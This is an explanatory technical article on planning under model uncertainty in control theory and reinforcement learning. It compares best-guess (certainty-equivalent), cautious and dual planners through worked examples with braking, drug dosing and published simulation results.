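# Planning with a single best-guess world model: when it makes agents reckless and when it makes them timid

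## Three ways to plan with an uncertain world model

An agent that learns about its surroundings by acting in them has to choose actions before it has finished learning. The simplest approach is to act as if its current best estimate of how the world works were exactly right. Control theorists, who study how to steer changing systems using feedback, call this certainty equivalence. Dual control is the study of what an agent loses by planning this way. An agent that accounts for its uncertainty can be cautious when it doesn't know what an action will do, and it can also act partly to find out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from the results of their own actions, call the same problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

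A driver in an unfamiliar rental car faces a simple version of this problem. The driver can't know whether the brakes are soft or sharp until they press the pedal.

### States, models and two kinds of uncertainty

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which for the driver is mainly position and speed. An action is something the agent can do, such as pressing the brake pedal with a certain force. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A cost is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, such as the difference between how much speed the driver meant to lose and how much the car lost.

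A world model represents how an agent's actions lead to outcomes and observations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely for a world with finitely many states. The true transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, and a world model is any approximation of that function with bounded error. The paper also proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines such a model, even if nobody built one in. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that every state can be reached from every other, so nothing in this world is irreversible. It shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

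Noise and ignorance both stop the driver from predicting the car exactly. Noise, such as a gust of wind or a patch of gravel, alters each braking by an amount that no experience lets the driver foresee. The driver is also ignorant of a fixed fact, the strength of the brakes, but every firm press supplies evidence that can reduce this ignorance. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that probability distributions capture both in the same way. This simplifies the mathematics, but a planner that receives only the total spread cannot determine how much of it an experiment would remove.

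The agent's posterior is its probability distribution over models or states, given the data it has seen so far. Experience narrows the driver's posterior over brake strength but does not make the gusts less random.

### One number for many possibilities

A point estimate is a single value or model that stands for everything the agent considers possible. Control engineers usually use the posterior mean. Another common choice is the most probable model. In machine learning, the point estimate is often a single trained network. The planner uses the one setting of weights that training produced and ignores other settings that would have fitted the data just as well.

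The choice among them can change the action a good deal. Suppose the rental company's cars have either soft brakes, which take 1 km/h off the speed for each unit of pedal pressure, or sharp ones, which take off 3 km/h. The driver wants to slow down by 12 km/h and puts a probability of 60% on soft brakes. A driver who plans with the most probable model assumes soft brakes and applies 12 units of pressure, which would take 36 km/h off a car with sharp ones. A driver who plans with the posterior mean of 1.8 km/h per unit applies about 6.7 units. If a little more evidence lowers the probability of soft brakes to 40%, the first driver's pressure drops to 4 units, while the second's drops only to about 5.5.

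No car in the fleet has brakes of the mean strength, 1.8, and the result depends on which quantity the driver averages. At even odds, the average strength is 2 km/h per unit of pressure, which calls for 6 units, but the average pressure needed per km/h is two thirds of a unit, which calls for 8. A single trained network might learn soft brakes, sharp brakes or something in between, depending on its training objective and starting weights.

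### The three planners in one car

The two kinds of brakes are equally likely, and the driver plans with their average strength. The driver has to slow by 12 km/h at each of two junctions, and the penalty is the squared difference between the actual and required speed loss, summed over both junctions. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that on a smooth road any press of 5 units or more reveals which brakes the car has, while bumps in the road completely hide the effect of any lighter press.

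A certainty-equivalent planner, or best-guess planner, replaces the posterior with its point estimate, here a strength of 2, and computes the action that would be best if that estimate were true. The driver presses with 6 units and expects a perfect result. The car loses either 6 km/h or 18, so it misses the target by 6 either way, for a penalty of 36. The press happened to be firm enough to reveal the brakes' strength, so the second junction goes perfectly. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls such learning "accidental". The planner uses what it learns, but it did not choose its action in order to learn.

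A cautious planner uses the whole posterior. For each possible press, it averages the cost over soft and sharp brakes, then picks the press with the lowest average, which is 4.8 units at an average cost of 28.8. This is lower than 6 because pressure multiplies the unknown strength, so a harder press widens the range of possible results. The cautious planner still does not account for what it will learn later. The driver learns nothing by pressing with 4.8 units, so they reach the second junction with the same even odds and press with 4.8 again, for a total cost of 57.6.

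A dual planner also calculates, for each possible first press, what the driver would know afterwards, what the best second press would then be, and what that second press would cost on average. It chooses a first press of 5 units. This costs 29 at the first junction, slightly more than the cautious press, but the driver learns enough from it to reduce the cost at the second junction to zero.

All three planners learn by updating their posterior after every observation, and then plan again. According to Tse, they differ in the information they use to plan. The best-guess and cautious planners use only the measurements already made, while the dual planner also uses a description of future measurements, including how accurate they will be.

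Now make the road rougher, so that only a press of 7 units or more reveals the brakes.

| Planner | First press, smooth road | Total expected cost | First press, rough road | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess | 6 | 36 | 6 | 72 |
| Cautious | 4.8 | 57.6 | 4.8 | 57.6 |
| Dual | 5 | 29 | 7 | 53 |

From here on, reckless means acting more strongly than the dual planner would in the same position, and timid means acting less strongly. On the smooth road, the best-guess driver is reckless and the cautious driver is timid. On the rough road, both are timid, although each presses the pedal as hard as on the smooth road. The dual planner is the standard for comparison because it has the same information as the other two and makes the best use of it, given the prior. A driver who already knew how the brakes respond would do better still, but a planner in this position lacks that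 knowledge and so can't copy that driver.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) reports the same reversal in simulations of a small system. A known drift and an action of unknown strength move a single number over two steps, and the aim is to keep that number near zero with little effort. For each of seven settings, the paper finds the best first action by simulating each candidate 10,000 times. The best-guess planner acted too strongly in five settings and too weakly in two. In one setting, the estimated strength was −0.5 with a variance of 0.5. The best-guess action was 5.30, while the optimal action was 2.46, and the stronger action raised the average loss from about 12.5 to 17.2. In another setting, the estimated strength was zero. The best-guess planner did nothing because it expected the action to have no effect, and the cautious planner also did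 nothing. The optimal first action was 1.67, which was large enough to show which direction the action moved the number, and it reduced the average loss from 24.1 to 17.6.

In five of the seven settings, though, the cautious planner came within half a percent of the optimal cost. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this mainly to the short horizon, but also to accidental learning. A planner with only two steps has little time to use new knowledge, so these results are weaker evidence about longer tasks.

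The planners differ more when the agent is more uncertain. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) compares a planner that accounts for how its uncertainty will change with one that keeps estimation and control separate. The experiment combined ten random state estimates with twenty levels of uncertainty, and in both test systems the gap between the two planners' actions grew steadily as the uncertainty rose. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a set of university lectures, shows that the cautious rule turns into the best-guess rule as the variance of the estimate goes to zero, whether or not the estimate is correct. Caution therefore doesn't protect against a confident mistake. For example, a driver who is wrongly certain that the brakes are soft will press just as hard under either rule.

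### Planning over beliefs

The theory of the dual planner began with the Moscow engineer A. A. Feldbaum, who introduced the idea in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal procedure in general form, and *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended it to systems with memory. Feldbaum used the word "dual" because a single action does two jobs. In the English wording used in Ram and Santamaria's *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control*, actions must be "investigators to some degree, but also directors to some degree". Control theorists now usually call the investigating part probing. They call an action's influence on later uncertainty, as distinct from its influence on the state, the dual effect.

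Feldbaum's solution uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. At the last junction, the driver has no later braking that learning could improve, so the dual planner does exactly what the cautious planner does. One junction earlier, the driver can weigh each press of the brake by its immediate loss plus the loss from the best continuation. But that continuation depends on what the driver will know by then as well as on where the car will be. The planner therefore includes the posterior in the state, which turns it into a belief state. In principle, the agent can plan over belief states just as it would over positions on a map.

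Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study about the smallest model in which this happens. The agent chooses an input *u* and observes *y* = θ*u* + *e*, where θ is an unknown constant and *e* is Gaussian noise with variance 1. For the driver, *u* is pedal pressure, θ is brake strength and *y* is the speed lost. If the prior over θ is Gaussian, two numbers describe the posterior completely, its mean *m* and its variance *P*. After one observation they become

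*m*′ = *m* + [*Pu* / (1 + *Pu*²)] (*y* − *um*)

*P*′ = *P* / (1 + *Pu*²)

The second line contains the dual effect. An input of zero leaves the variance where it was. Starting from *P* = 1, an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The exact dual planner then solves, for each time *t* and each pair (*m*, *P*),

*J*ₜ(*m*, *P*) = min over *u* of { *g*(*m*, *P*, *u*) + E[ *J*ₜ₊₁(*m*′, *P*′) ] }

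Here *g* is the expected cost of the present step, *J* is the lowest expected total cost from that point on, and E averages over the observations that might arrive. The best-guess planner solves a simpler problem in which θ equals *m*. The cautious planner accounts for *P* but computes the future as if *P* would not change. The dual planner's equation has no separate bonus for curiosity. Information has value only because it lowers the cost of later decisions, so the planner has no reason to probe for facts it will never use.

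Wang and colleagues note that even for this model, the recursion generally has no closed-form solution. Klenske and Hennig worked through a similar case, a one-dimensional system with one unknown number and two decisions, and had to estimate the average by random sampling. They knew of no successful solution of that kind for longer horizons with a continuous state.

Larger problems need far larger tables. One of Tse's test systems has three state variables and six unknown parameters. Describing a Gaussian belief about these nine quantities takes nine means and 45 variances and covariances, so a table with only ten values for each of those 54 numbers would have 10⁵⁴ entries. Non-Gaussian beliefs may need even more numbers, and Tse warns that the description can keep growing as observations accumulate.

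Exact solutions exist for special cases. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives one for linear systems with a single input. The solution assumes that the agent already knows how the system moves without input and that an imagined opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The resulting policy adds a random component to its actions while data are scarce and becomes an ordinary best-guess controller once it has enough data.

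In other cases, designers approximate, as Bar-Shalom and Tse did by keeping only the mean and covariance of the belief and estimating future costs around a planned path. Computing twenty decisions for a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, a mainframe of the period. They say the method needed significantly more computing than certainty equivalence.

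Best-guess planning avoids nearly all of this work. An engineer can combine any estimation method with any planner written for a fully known world, and improve either one without changing the other. This largely explains why it is, according to Wang and colleagues, the most widely used policy for control problems in which the agent observes only part of the relevant state. It is optimal in one classic family of problems, those with known linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

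## When acting on the best guess is optimal

The simplest member of this family is a single braking by a driver who knows the car. Suppose the brakes take exactly 2 km/h off the speed for each unit of pressure. The driver wants to lose 12 km/h, but gusts and gravel add a random amount *e* to the speed lost, with mean zero and variance σ². A press of *u* units costs (2*u* + *e* − 12)². Multiplying this out gives a term in *e* that averages to zero and a term in *e*² that averages to σ², so

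expected cost = (2*u* − 12)² + σ²

The driver can't change σ² by pressing harder or softer, so the best press is 6 units however strong the gusts are. Gusts with a standard deviation of 3 km/h add 9 to the average squared error, and gusts twice as strong add 36. The best press does depend on the average disturbance. On a downhill stretch that reduces the expected speed loss by 2 km/h, it rises to 7 units. Random speedometer error has the same effect as gusts, because uncertainty about the current speed also adds a constant to the average squared error.

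In the rental fleet, 2 was only the average strength, so the expected cost was (2*u* − 12)² + *u*², and the second term does depend on the press.

The result also depends on the penalty being the square of the error. Suppose instead that, because there is a wall ahead, the penalty is 9 for each km/h the car slows too little and 1 for each km/h it slows too much. If gusts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the best brake press rises from 6 units to about 7.9. If the gusts are twice as strong, it rises to about 9.8. The driver therefore has to account for the spread of the gusts, even with perfect knowledge of the brakes.

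### Many steps and a hidden state

Longer tasks keep the same structure. Let the state follow *x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + *w*, where the agent knows *a* and *b* and the noise *w* has mean zero and variance σ², and let each step cost *qx*² + *ru*². Working backwards, suppose that the lowest cost from the next step onwards has the form *px*² + *d*. Its average over the noise is *p*(*ax* + *bu*)² + *p*σ² + *d*, and only the first term depends on the action. The best action is therefore

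*u* = −*Lx*, with *L* = *abp* / (*r* + *b*²*p*)

Putting this action back into the cost gives another multiple of *x*² plus another constant, so the argument repeats at every earlier step.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* runs the calculation for an endless task with *a* = 0.9, *b* = *q* = *r* = 1 and future costs discounted by 5% per step. As the standard deviation of the noise increases from 0 to 3, the best action stays at about −0.52 times the state, while the part of the total cost due to noise rises from zero to about 250.

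Economists were the first to show that acting on the best guess can be optimal. Herbert Simon published the result in 1956 and Henri Theil extended it in 1957, for decision makers who can see their own situation but must forecast outside variables such as demand. QuantEcon describes their result as a decision rule in two parts, a forecast that depends only on how the outside world behaves and a rule for turning forecasts into decisions that depends only on the decision maker's aims and technology. If demand starts to behave differently, a firm has to redo its forecasts but can keep the second part. Bricker's lecture notes give the production-planning model that Simon developed with three colleagues, in which a factory chooses its output and workforce given its stock and last period's workforce. When all the costs are quadratic, the manager needs to know expected demand but not how widely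 demand varies.

Control engineers needed a stronger result because their sensors seldom measure the whole state. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the agent receives only a linear measurement of the state with added Gaussian noise. It computes the posterior mean *x̂* with a Kalman filter, which updates the mean and covariance after each measurement. The optimal action is *u* = −*Lx̂*, with the same *L* that would be optimal if the agent could see the state and there were no noise.

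The proof in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) rewrites the expected total cost as a constant plus a sum of squares. In one dimension, each square is a positive number times (*u* + *Lx̂*)², so choosing *u* = −*Lx̂* makes them all zero. The constant comes from the uncertain starting state, the noise and the estimation errors. No policy can reduce it, since in this model the agent's actions don't affect how well it knows the state.

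This result is the best-known case of the separation principle, which lets an engineer design the estimator and the controller separately without losing performance. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) uses the term in a weaker sense, in which the estimator passes the whole posterior to the controller. Separation in this sense holds for very general models. Even the dual planner separates in this way, since it first updates its belief and then acts on it. Certainty equivalence is a much stronger property, under which the controller needs only the posterior mean and can use the same rule as in a fully known world.

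Derpich and Yüksel (2022) point out in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that separation does not require the Gaussian noise assumed in LQG, as long as the system and the measurements are linear. With other kinds of noise, the posterior mean is no longer a linear function of the measurements, so it is harder to compute, but acting on it remains optimal. Having a single agent that remembers everything it has seen and done matters more than having Gaussian noise. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, recalls Hans Witsenhausen's counterexample, in which two controllers act on different information and cannot share it. Linear rules can then be strictly worse than nonlinear ones, even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

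Engineers use the recipe far outside the family of problems for which it is optimal. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, taught it to economists as a general design method for nonlinear systems. The designer first assumes there is no uncertainty and computes an ideal path, then builds an estimator, and finally corrects the estimated deviations from the path. Athans called the method suboptimal but defended it, arguing that no computer could solve the full problem by dynamic programming. The same trade-off appears in *Online Digital Twins* (2026), a study of simulations that use measurements to stay in step with a physical process. Planning from the mean of the simulated states takes less computing there, but it ignores the uncertainty about the state and the effect of future observations.

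### Averaging actions instead of parameters

"Replace the unknown by its mean" is an ambiguous instruction, as the two possible averages in the rental fleet showed. *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) shows that the ambiguity is general. An engineer can write the same random quantity as *a* or as *b*², where *b* = √*a*, and the mean of *a* usually differs from the square of the mean of *b*. Two engineers with the same system could therefore disagree about whether certainty equivalence holds for it.

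Under their definition, the engineer takes each possible value of the unknowns, finds the action that would be best for an agent who knew that value, and averages these actions given the measurements so far. The fleet driver would need 12 units for soft brakes and 4 for sharp ones, so the certainty-equivalent press is 8 however the engineer writes the model. This settles what the term means, but it doesn't make the action good. The cautious press is 4.8 units, and 8 is further from it than the 6 units that would be best for brakes of average strength.

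In the LQG problem, an agent that knew everything would choose −*Lx* plus a correction for the present and future noise. Past measurements contain no information about that noise, so the correction averages to zero, leaving −*Lx̂*. Van de Water and Willems use this argument to prove that LQG is also certainty equivalent under their definition.

### When actions leave the estimation error alone

In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse looked for the property of LQG that makes the best guess optimal. They kept the linear dynamics and quadratic cost but allowed any sensor, including nonlinear ones. Their condition for the best guess to be optimal is that the covariance of the estimation error, given everything the agent has observed, does not depend on its past actions. The actions then have no dual effect "of second order", a term that refers to effects on variances and covariances.

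Corva gives a numerical example. The state is a single number that changes by the chosen action plus noise, and the prior, the movement noise and the sensor noise all have variance 1. The sensor reading reduces the agent's variance from 2 to 2/3, whether the action was 0 or 2, because the action shifts the posterior's centre but not its width. If the variance of the sensor noise instead grows with distance from zero, as 1 + *x*², the action 0 still leaves a variance of 2/3, but the action 2 leaves about 1.43. The reading then provides roughly a third as much information after the action 2 as after the action 0.

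The condition is sufficient because the expected loss over the remaining steps in these problems has two parts. The first is quadratic, and the best guess handles it correctly. The second is the sum of the future estimation errors, each weighted by the harm it does. If actions can't influence the errors, the second part is constant and doesn't affect which action is best.

Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed the converse, that if the best guess is optimal for every quadratic cost, the actions must have no dual effect. They argued that changing the penalty on effort moves the best-guess action but not the error term, so the error term couldn't have its minimum at the best-guess action for every penalty unless it was flat. Almost fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel found a gap in this argument. When the estimated state is zero, the best-guess action is zero for every penalty, so the error term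 can have its minimum there without being flat.

The counterexample shows that acting on the best guess can be optimal even when the action affects the estimation error. It has three time steps and a sensor that shows nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. The state starts with mean zero, so acting on the best guess means doing nothing at the first step. Doing nothing also makes the sign at the second step most informative, because positive and negative values are then equally likely. If the state carries over fully from one step to the next, its variance before the reading is 2. The sign reduces this to about 0.73, but after a very strong push in either direction, the agent would know the sign in advance and the variance would stay near 2.

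The example depends on its symmetry. If the state started with a mean of 1, a controller acting on the best guess would push it only part of the way to zero, because the objective penalizes effort. The most informative push would bring the mean all the way to zero, and the best action would lie between the two. The correction therefore matters more for the logic of the theorem than for the range of problems in which an engineer can trust a best guess.

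Derpich and Yüksel propose a replacement condition that is more useful in practice. The 1974 condition requires that no possible sequence of actions affect the error. Theirs requires only that the average squared error be the same for every policy in a restricted set, which must include an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. They illustrate it with a sensor that is exact while the state stays within certain limits and noisy beyond them. A sensible controller always keeps the state within those limits, so acting on the best guess is optimal. The 1974 condition fails here because an extremely large action would push the state outside them.

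### Learning that leaves the expected future cost unchanged

Wang and colleagues look for a dual effect in the expected cost instead of the posterior. Their model is *y* = θ*u* + *e*, where the belief about θ has mean *m* and variance *P*. The 1974 condition fails in this model because a stronger input *u* leaves a smaller posterior variance for θ.

The conditions that make acting on the best guess optimal assume away any reason for caution and allow only immediate costs that the best guess already minimises. Suppose the agent should set *u* equal to θ and pays (*u* − θ)², and its belief about θ is Gaussian with mean *m* and variance *P*. The expected cost is (*u* − *m*)² + *P*, which is lowest at *u* = *m*. The cost need not be quadratic. If the agent pays (*u* − θ)⁴ instead, the expected cost is (*u* − *m*)⁴ + 6*P*(*u* − *m*)² + 3*P*², which is also lowest at *u* = *m*. The braking task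 does not meet these conditions because its expected cost contains *u*²*P*.

What remains is the effect of learning on the cost-to-go *J*(*m*, *P*), the expected cost of all later steps. Write η for the variance that an observation removes. The update then takes the form

*m*′ = *m* + √η *w*,  *P*′ = *P* − η,  η = *P*²*u*² / (1 + *Pu*²)

where *w* is a standard normal random number. The uncertainty that leaves the variance turns up again as uncertainty about where the new mean will land.

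Now take *J* = *m*² + λ*P*. The expected value of *m*′² is *m*² + η, so the expected cost-to-go after the observation is *m*² + λ*P* + (1 − λ)η. With λ = 1, the η term vanishes, so the expected future cost doesn't depend on the action, even though the posterior does, and the best guess is optimal for this step. With λ = 2, removing a unit of variance lowers the expected cost by one unit, and for *m* = 1 and *P* = 1 the best action rises from 1 to about 1.20. With λ = ½ and the same *m* and *P*, learning raises the expected cost and the best action falls to about 0.86. This last case can arise only when *J* is an approximation to the true cost-to-go, because an agent that acts optimally later can always ignore what it has learned, so learning can't raise its true expected cost.

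For smooth functions that don't grow too fast, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected cost-to-go is independent of the action, at every belief, exactly when

∂*J*/∂*P* = ½ ∂²*J*/∂*m*²

This is the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads along a rod, with the mean in place of position and the variance in place of time. The difference between the two sides, called the source, measures how much the agent saves per unit of variance removed when it learns only a little. For *m*² + λ*P*, the source is λ − 1.

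Let φ(θ) be the cost-to-go for an agent that knows θ. A cost-to-go solves the equation exactly when it equals the average of φ(θ) over the present belief. The later cost then depends on θ but not on how well the agent knows θ. Learning θ may raise or lower the agent's estimate of the later cost, but it doesn't lower the estimate on average.

Any other well-behaved cost-to-go can be written in exactly one way as the sum of this average and a remainder that is zero when *P* is zero. The remainder is the extra cost of not knowing θ, and it is the agent's only reason to explore. It can also be zero for some positive values of *P*. For example, if the later cost is *P* − γ when *P* exceeds some tolerance γ and zero otherwise, an agent whose variance is already below γ gains nothing from further accuracy and can act on its best guess.

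The theorem covers one step of the backward calculation, for a given cost-to-go. It doesn't show that a real problem produces such a cost-to-go at every step, so the best guess is certain to be optimal only at the final decision. The paper's own quadratic example doesn't produce one at every step. With two decisions left, the agent that tries to match θ will set its last action to *m*′ and incur an average cost of *P*′. An agent that knew θ would incur no cost, so this cost-to-go is all remainder. For *m* = 1 and *P* = 1, the optimal first action is again about 1.20, with an expected total cost of 1.45, compared with 1.50 for the best guess.

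### When the assumptions fail

A best guess can be nearly optimal in problems that break these conditions slightly. Mahajan's (2025) talk *Sub-optimality bounds for Certainty Equivalence in POMDPs* bounds the loss when the agent sees the state only partly, without assuming linearity or Gaussian noise. The bound grows with the expected distance between the true state and the estimate, in the worst history the agent could face, and with how sharply costs and outcomes change between neighbouring states. If a sensor is never wrong by more than a distance *r* and the costs and dynamics have bounded slopes, the loss is at most proportional to *r*. The same analysis covers unknown parameters, and the bound can stay finite over an endless task if the estimates improve fast enough, which may depend on the agent's own actions. Mahajan also names a case in which the method fails completely. If the agent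 could observe the true state at a cost, a best-guess planner would never do so, because it plans as if it already knew the state.

Four failures do the most damage:

- The agent doesn't know how strongly its action works. The action then multiplies the uncertainty, so the variance in the expected cost is no longer a constant.
- The action affects what the agent observes. It then also determines how accurate the next estimate will be, and *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) finds cases in which the LQG rule is the worst choice among all nearby actions.
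- The stakes are not quadratic. If errors in one direction cost more, the best action moves away from the mean as the spread grows.
- The agent can't undo the action. A best-guess planner expects to learn nothing new, so it puts no value on keeping the choice open.

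## Caution and probing, the two corrections that a best guess leaves out

When an agent doesn't know how strongly its action works, a stronger action widens the range of possible results, which is a reason to hold back. It also shows more clearly what the action does, which is a reason to push harder. A best-guess planner ignores both effects. Only the reason to hold back applies to a single decision, and a few lines of algebra give its size.

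### One dose of an unfamiliar drug

A doctor wants to lower a patient's blood pressure by *y*∗ points with a new drug. Each unit of the drug lowers it by *b* points, so a dose of *u* units produces a drop of *y* = *bu* + *e*, where *e* is natural variation with mean zero and variance σ². The doctor's belief about *b* has mean *m* and variance *P*. If the loss is the squared distance from the target and *e* is independent of *b*, then

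expected loss = (*mu* − *y*∗)² + *Pu*² + σ²

The best-guess doctor ignores the middle term and gives *y*∗/*m* units. This dose hits the target on average and has an expected loss of *Py*∗²/*m*², apart from noise. The cautious doctor minimizes the whole expression and gives

*u* = *my*∗ / (*m*² + *P*)

with an expected loss of *Py*∗²/(*m*² + *P*). Giving no drug at all costs *y*∗². The best-guess dose is therefore worse than no treatment exactly when *P* exceeds *m*², that is, when the standard deviation of the drug's effect is larger than its mean.

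With *m* = 1 and *P* = 1, there is a 16% chance that the drug raises blood pressure if the belief is normal. For a target of 10 points, the best-guess dose is 10 units. This dose hits the target on average, but the result has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the expected loss is 100, the same as for doing nothing. The cautious dose of 5 units falls 5 points short on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so its expected loss is 25 + 25 = 50. A best-guess calculation puts the loss from 10 units at zero, so the doctor cannot see the risk from it.

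Caution lowers the dose much less for a familiar drug. The cautious dose is the best-guess dose multiplied by *m*²/(*m*² + *P*). This cuts the dose by 20% if the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, but by only 1% if it is a tenth of the mean.

The doctor does learn more from the larger dose. With a normal belief and noise of variance 1, a dose of *u* reduces the variance of the belief from *P* to *P*/(1 + *Pu*²), as in the model of Wang and colleagues. If the variance starts at 1, it falls to about 0.04 after a dose of 5 and to about 0.01 after a dose of 10. The best-guess doctor gains this extra accuracy by accident, and it is useful only if there is another decision to make.

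### Brainard's advice to central banks

Economists know the cautious formula from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). Barlevy's *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010) retells the argument using a central bank that sees a shock coming and wants to keep inflation on target. If the bank knew how strongly its interest rate affects inflation, it would offset the whole shock. If it is unsure, it should offset only part of the shock, because a large change in the rate makes inflation more volatile. Uncertainty about other influences on inflation doesn't change the best response.

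Brainard also found that a policymaker with a single target should generally use every available instrument. Suppose the doctor has two drugs with independent effects, each with *m* = 1 and *P* = 1. A best-guess planner is indifferent between 10 units of one drug and 5 units of each, although the expected loss is 100 for the first and 50 for the second. The cautious plan is about 3.3 units of each, with an expected loss of about 33. The second drug lets a cautious planner diversify, even though it adds nothing to a best-guess plan because its average effect is the same.

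Uncertainty sometimes calls for a stronger response, as in the later work by Chow, Craine and Söderström that Barlevy cites. In the one-step problem, this can happen if the action's strength and the disturbance are correlated. If *b* and *e* have covariance *c*, the cautious dose becomes (*my*∗ − *c*)/(*m*² + *P*), and Ritschel gives the same correction for systems with several unknown parameters. Suppose that the drug works best in patients whose blood pressure is about to rise, with *c* = −12, which requires natural variation with a standard deviation of at least 12 points. The cautious dose is then 11 units, more than the best-guess dose, because the drug partly cancels the natural variation.

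Economists have also objected that Brainard's policymaker has to know the probabilities, and according to Barlevy, critics doubt that a bank unsure how to model the economy could assign them. The formula is sensitive to *P*. A doctor who believes *P* is 0.1 when it is actually 1 gives about 9.1 units and has an expected loss of 83, most of the way back to the loss from using the best guess.

### Splitting the expected cost into three terms

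When more decisions will follow, the planner has to weigh caution against the value of learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate algorithm separates the two. For each candidate action, it predicts the next state and plans a path from there as if nothing were uncertain. It then estimates how departures from that path would change the cost, keeping terms up to second order.

The result is a sum of three terms. The deterministic term is the cost of the action and the planned path if every estimate is right. The caution term covers the uncertainty before the next measurement and the noise that will arrive later. The action can't remove this uncertainty, but it can change how much harm the uncertainty does, just as a larger dose multiplies the effect of the doctor's uncertainty about the drug. The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions, which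 the action can reduce by making the measurements in between more informative.

The algorithm weights each remaining uncertainty by how much it would harm later decisions. These weights approximate the value of information and are never negative.

The doctor's problem illustrates the three terms. Suppose the drug wears off and the patient needs another 10-point reduction a month later. The doctor updates the belief about *b* after the first dose. The second dose is the last, so the cautious choice is best then. The table omits the loss from noise, which is 1 at each visit.

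| First dose | Average miss, squared | Loss from uncertain effect | Expected loss at second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 (cautious) | 25 | 25 | 13.9 | 63.9 |
| 5.5 (dual) | 20.25 | 30.25 | 12.7 | 63.2 |
| 10 (best guess) | 0 | 100 | 7.3 | 107.3 |

Raising the first dose from 5 to 5.5 units adds 0.5 to the loss at the first visit and reduces the loss at the second by about 1.1. Raising it further to 10 units would add another 49.5 at the first visit and reduce the second visit's loss by only about 5.4, because the 5.5-unit dose has already removed most of the uncertainty. The correction for probing is therefore small in this problem, and the cautious doctor is slightly timid without it. The correction for caution is large, which makes the best-guess doctor very reckless.

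The last row assumes that the doctor switches to the cautious rule at the second visit. A doctor who keeps using the best guess would give a dose of 10 divided by the new estimate of *b*. That estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the dose has no upper limit and the expected loss is infinite. A penalty on large doses would make the expected loss finite, but rare, extreme doses could still account for most of it.

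Some designers replace the probing calculation with a fixed bonus for learning. In the one-step problem, a rule in Ritschel's lectures becomes *u* = *my*∗/(*m*² − ρ*P*). Setting ρ = −1 gives the cautious dose, ρ = 0 gives the best-guess dose, and a small positive ρ gives a larger dose than either.

### Seven simulated cases

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested the algorithm in their two-step simulations, where the state starts at zero and follows

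*x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + *c* + *v*

where *a* and the drift *c* are known, *v* is noise and *b* is an unknown constant. The cost is half the weighted sum of the squared states and squared actions. In six of the seven cases, *b* has a prior mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.5, so *P* is twice *m*². In case IV the mean is zero.

Each of the 10,000 runs for a candidate first action drew a value of *b* from the prior, applied the action, updated the estimate and then took the best final action. All candidates used the same random draws, which made small differences in cost easier to detect. The next table shows the first action under each rule, with the average cost in brackets.

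| Case | Best guess | Cautious | Three-term algorithm | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.53 (18.16) | 1.71 (17.24) | 1.33 (17.35) | 1.63 (17.23) |
| II | 5.30 (17.18) | 2.69 (12.53) | 2.00 (12.65) | 2.46 (12.50) |
| III | 5.30 (18.47) | 2.69 (14.55) | 2.04 (15.07) | 2.85 (14.54) |
| IV | 0 (24.10) | 0 (24.10) | 2.40 (18.70) | 1.67 (17.60) |
| V | 1.51 (2.11) | 0.77 (1.89) | 0.58 (1.93) | 0.89 (1.88) |
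| VI | 1.25 (1.56) | 0.62 (1.41) | 0.55 (1.42) | 0.70 (1.41) |
| VII | 0.34 (0.66) | 0.49 (0.63) | 0.08 (0.68) | 0.85 (0.61) |

In Case II, accidental learning partly makes up for a reckless action. The model's equations give the expected cost of the first step, and subtracting it from the simulated total gives the cost of the second. The best-guess action of 5.30 has a first-step cost of about 10.3, compared with only 6.2 for doing nothing. But it also reduces the variance of *b* from 0.5 to about 0.007, so the second-step cost is 6.9, compared with 13.2 after doing nothing. The total is therefore lower for the best-guess action, at 17.2, than for doing nothing, at 19.4. The optimal action of 2.46 does much better than either. Its first-step cost is 4.8, and it reduces the variance to about 0.03, which is low enough to keep the second-step cost to 7.7.

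In case II, the optimal first action is weaker than the cautious one. The cautious planner expects to know no more at the second step than it does now, so it plans a weak second action and tries to do more of the work at once. The optimal planner expects to know more by then, so it can leave more of the work until later. Anticipating learning can therefore make the first action weaker as well as stronger.

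The three-term algorithm probes in case IV, where the best-guess and cautious planners do nothing. Its action of 2.40 overshoots the optimum but still achieves most of the possible saving.

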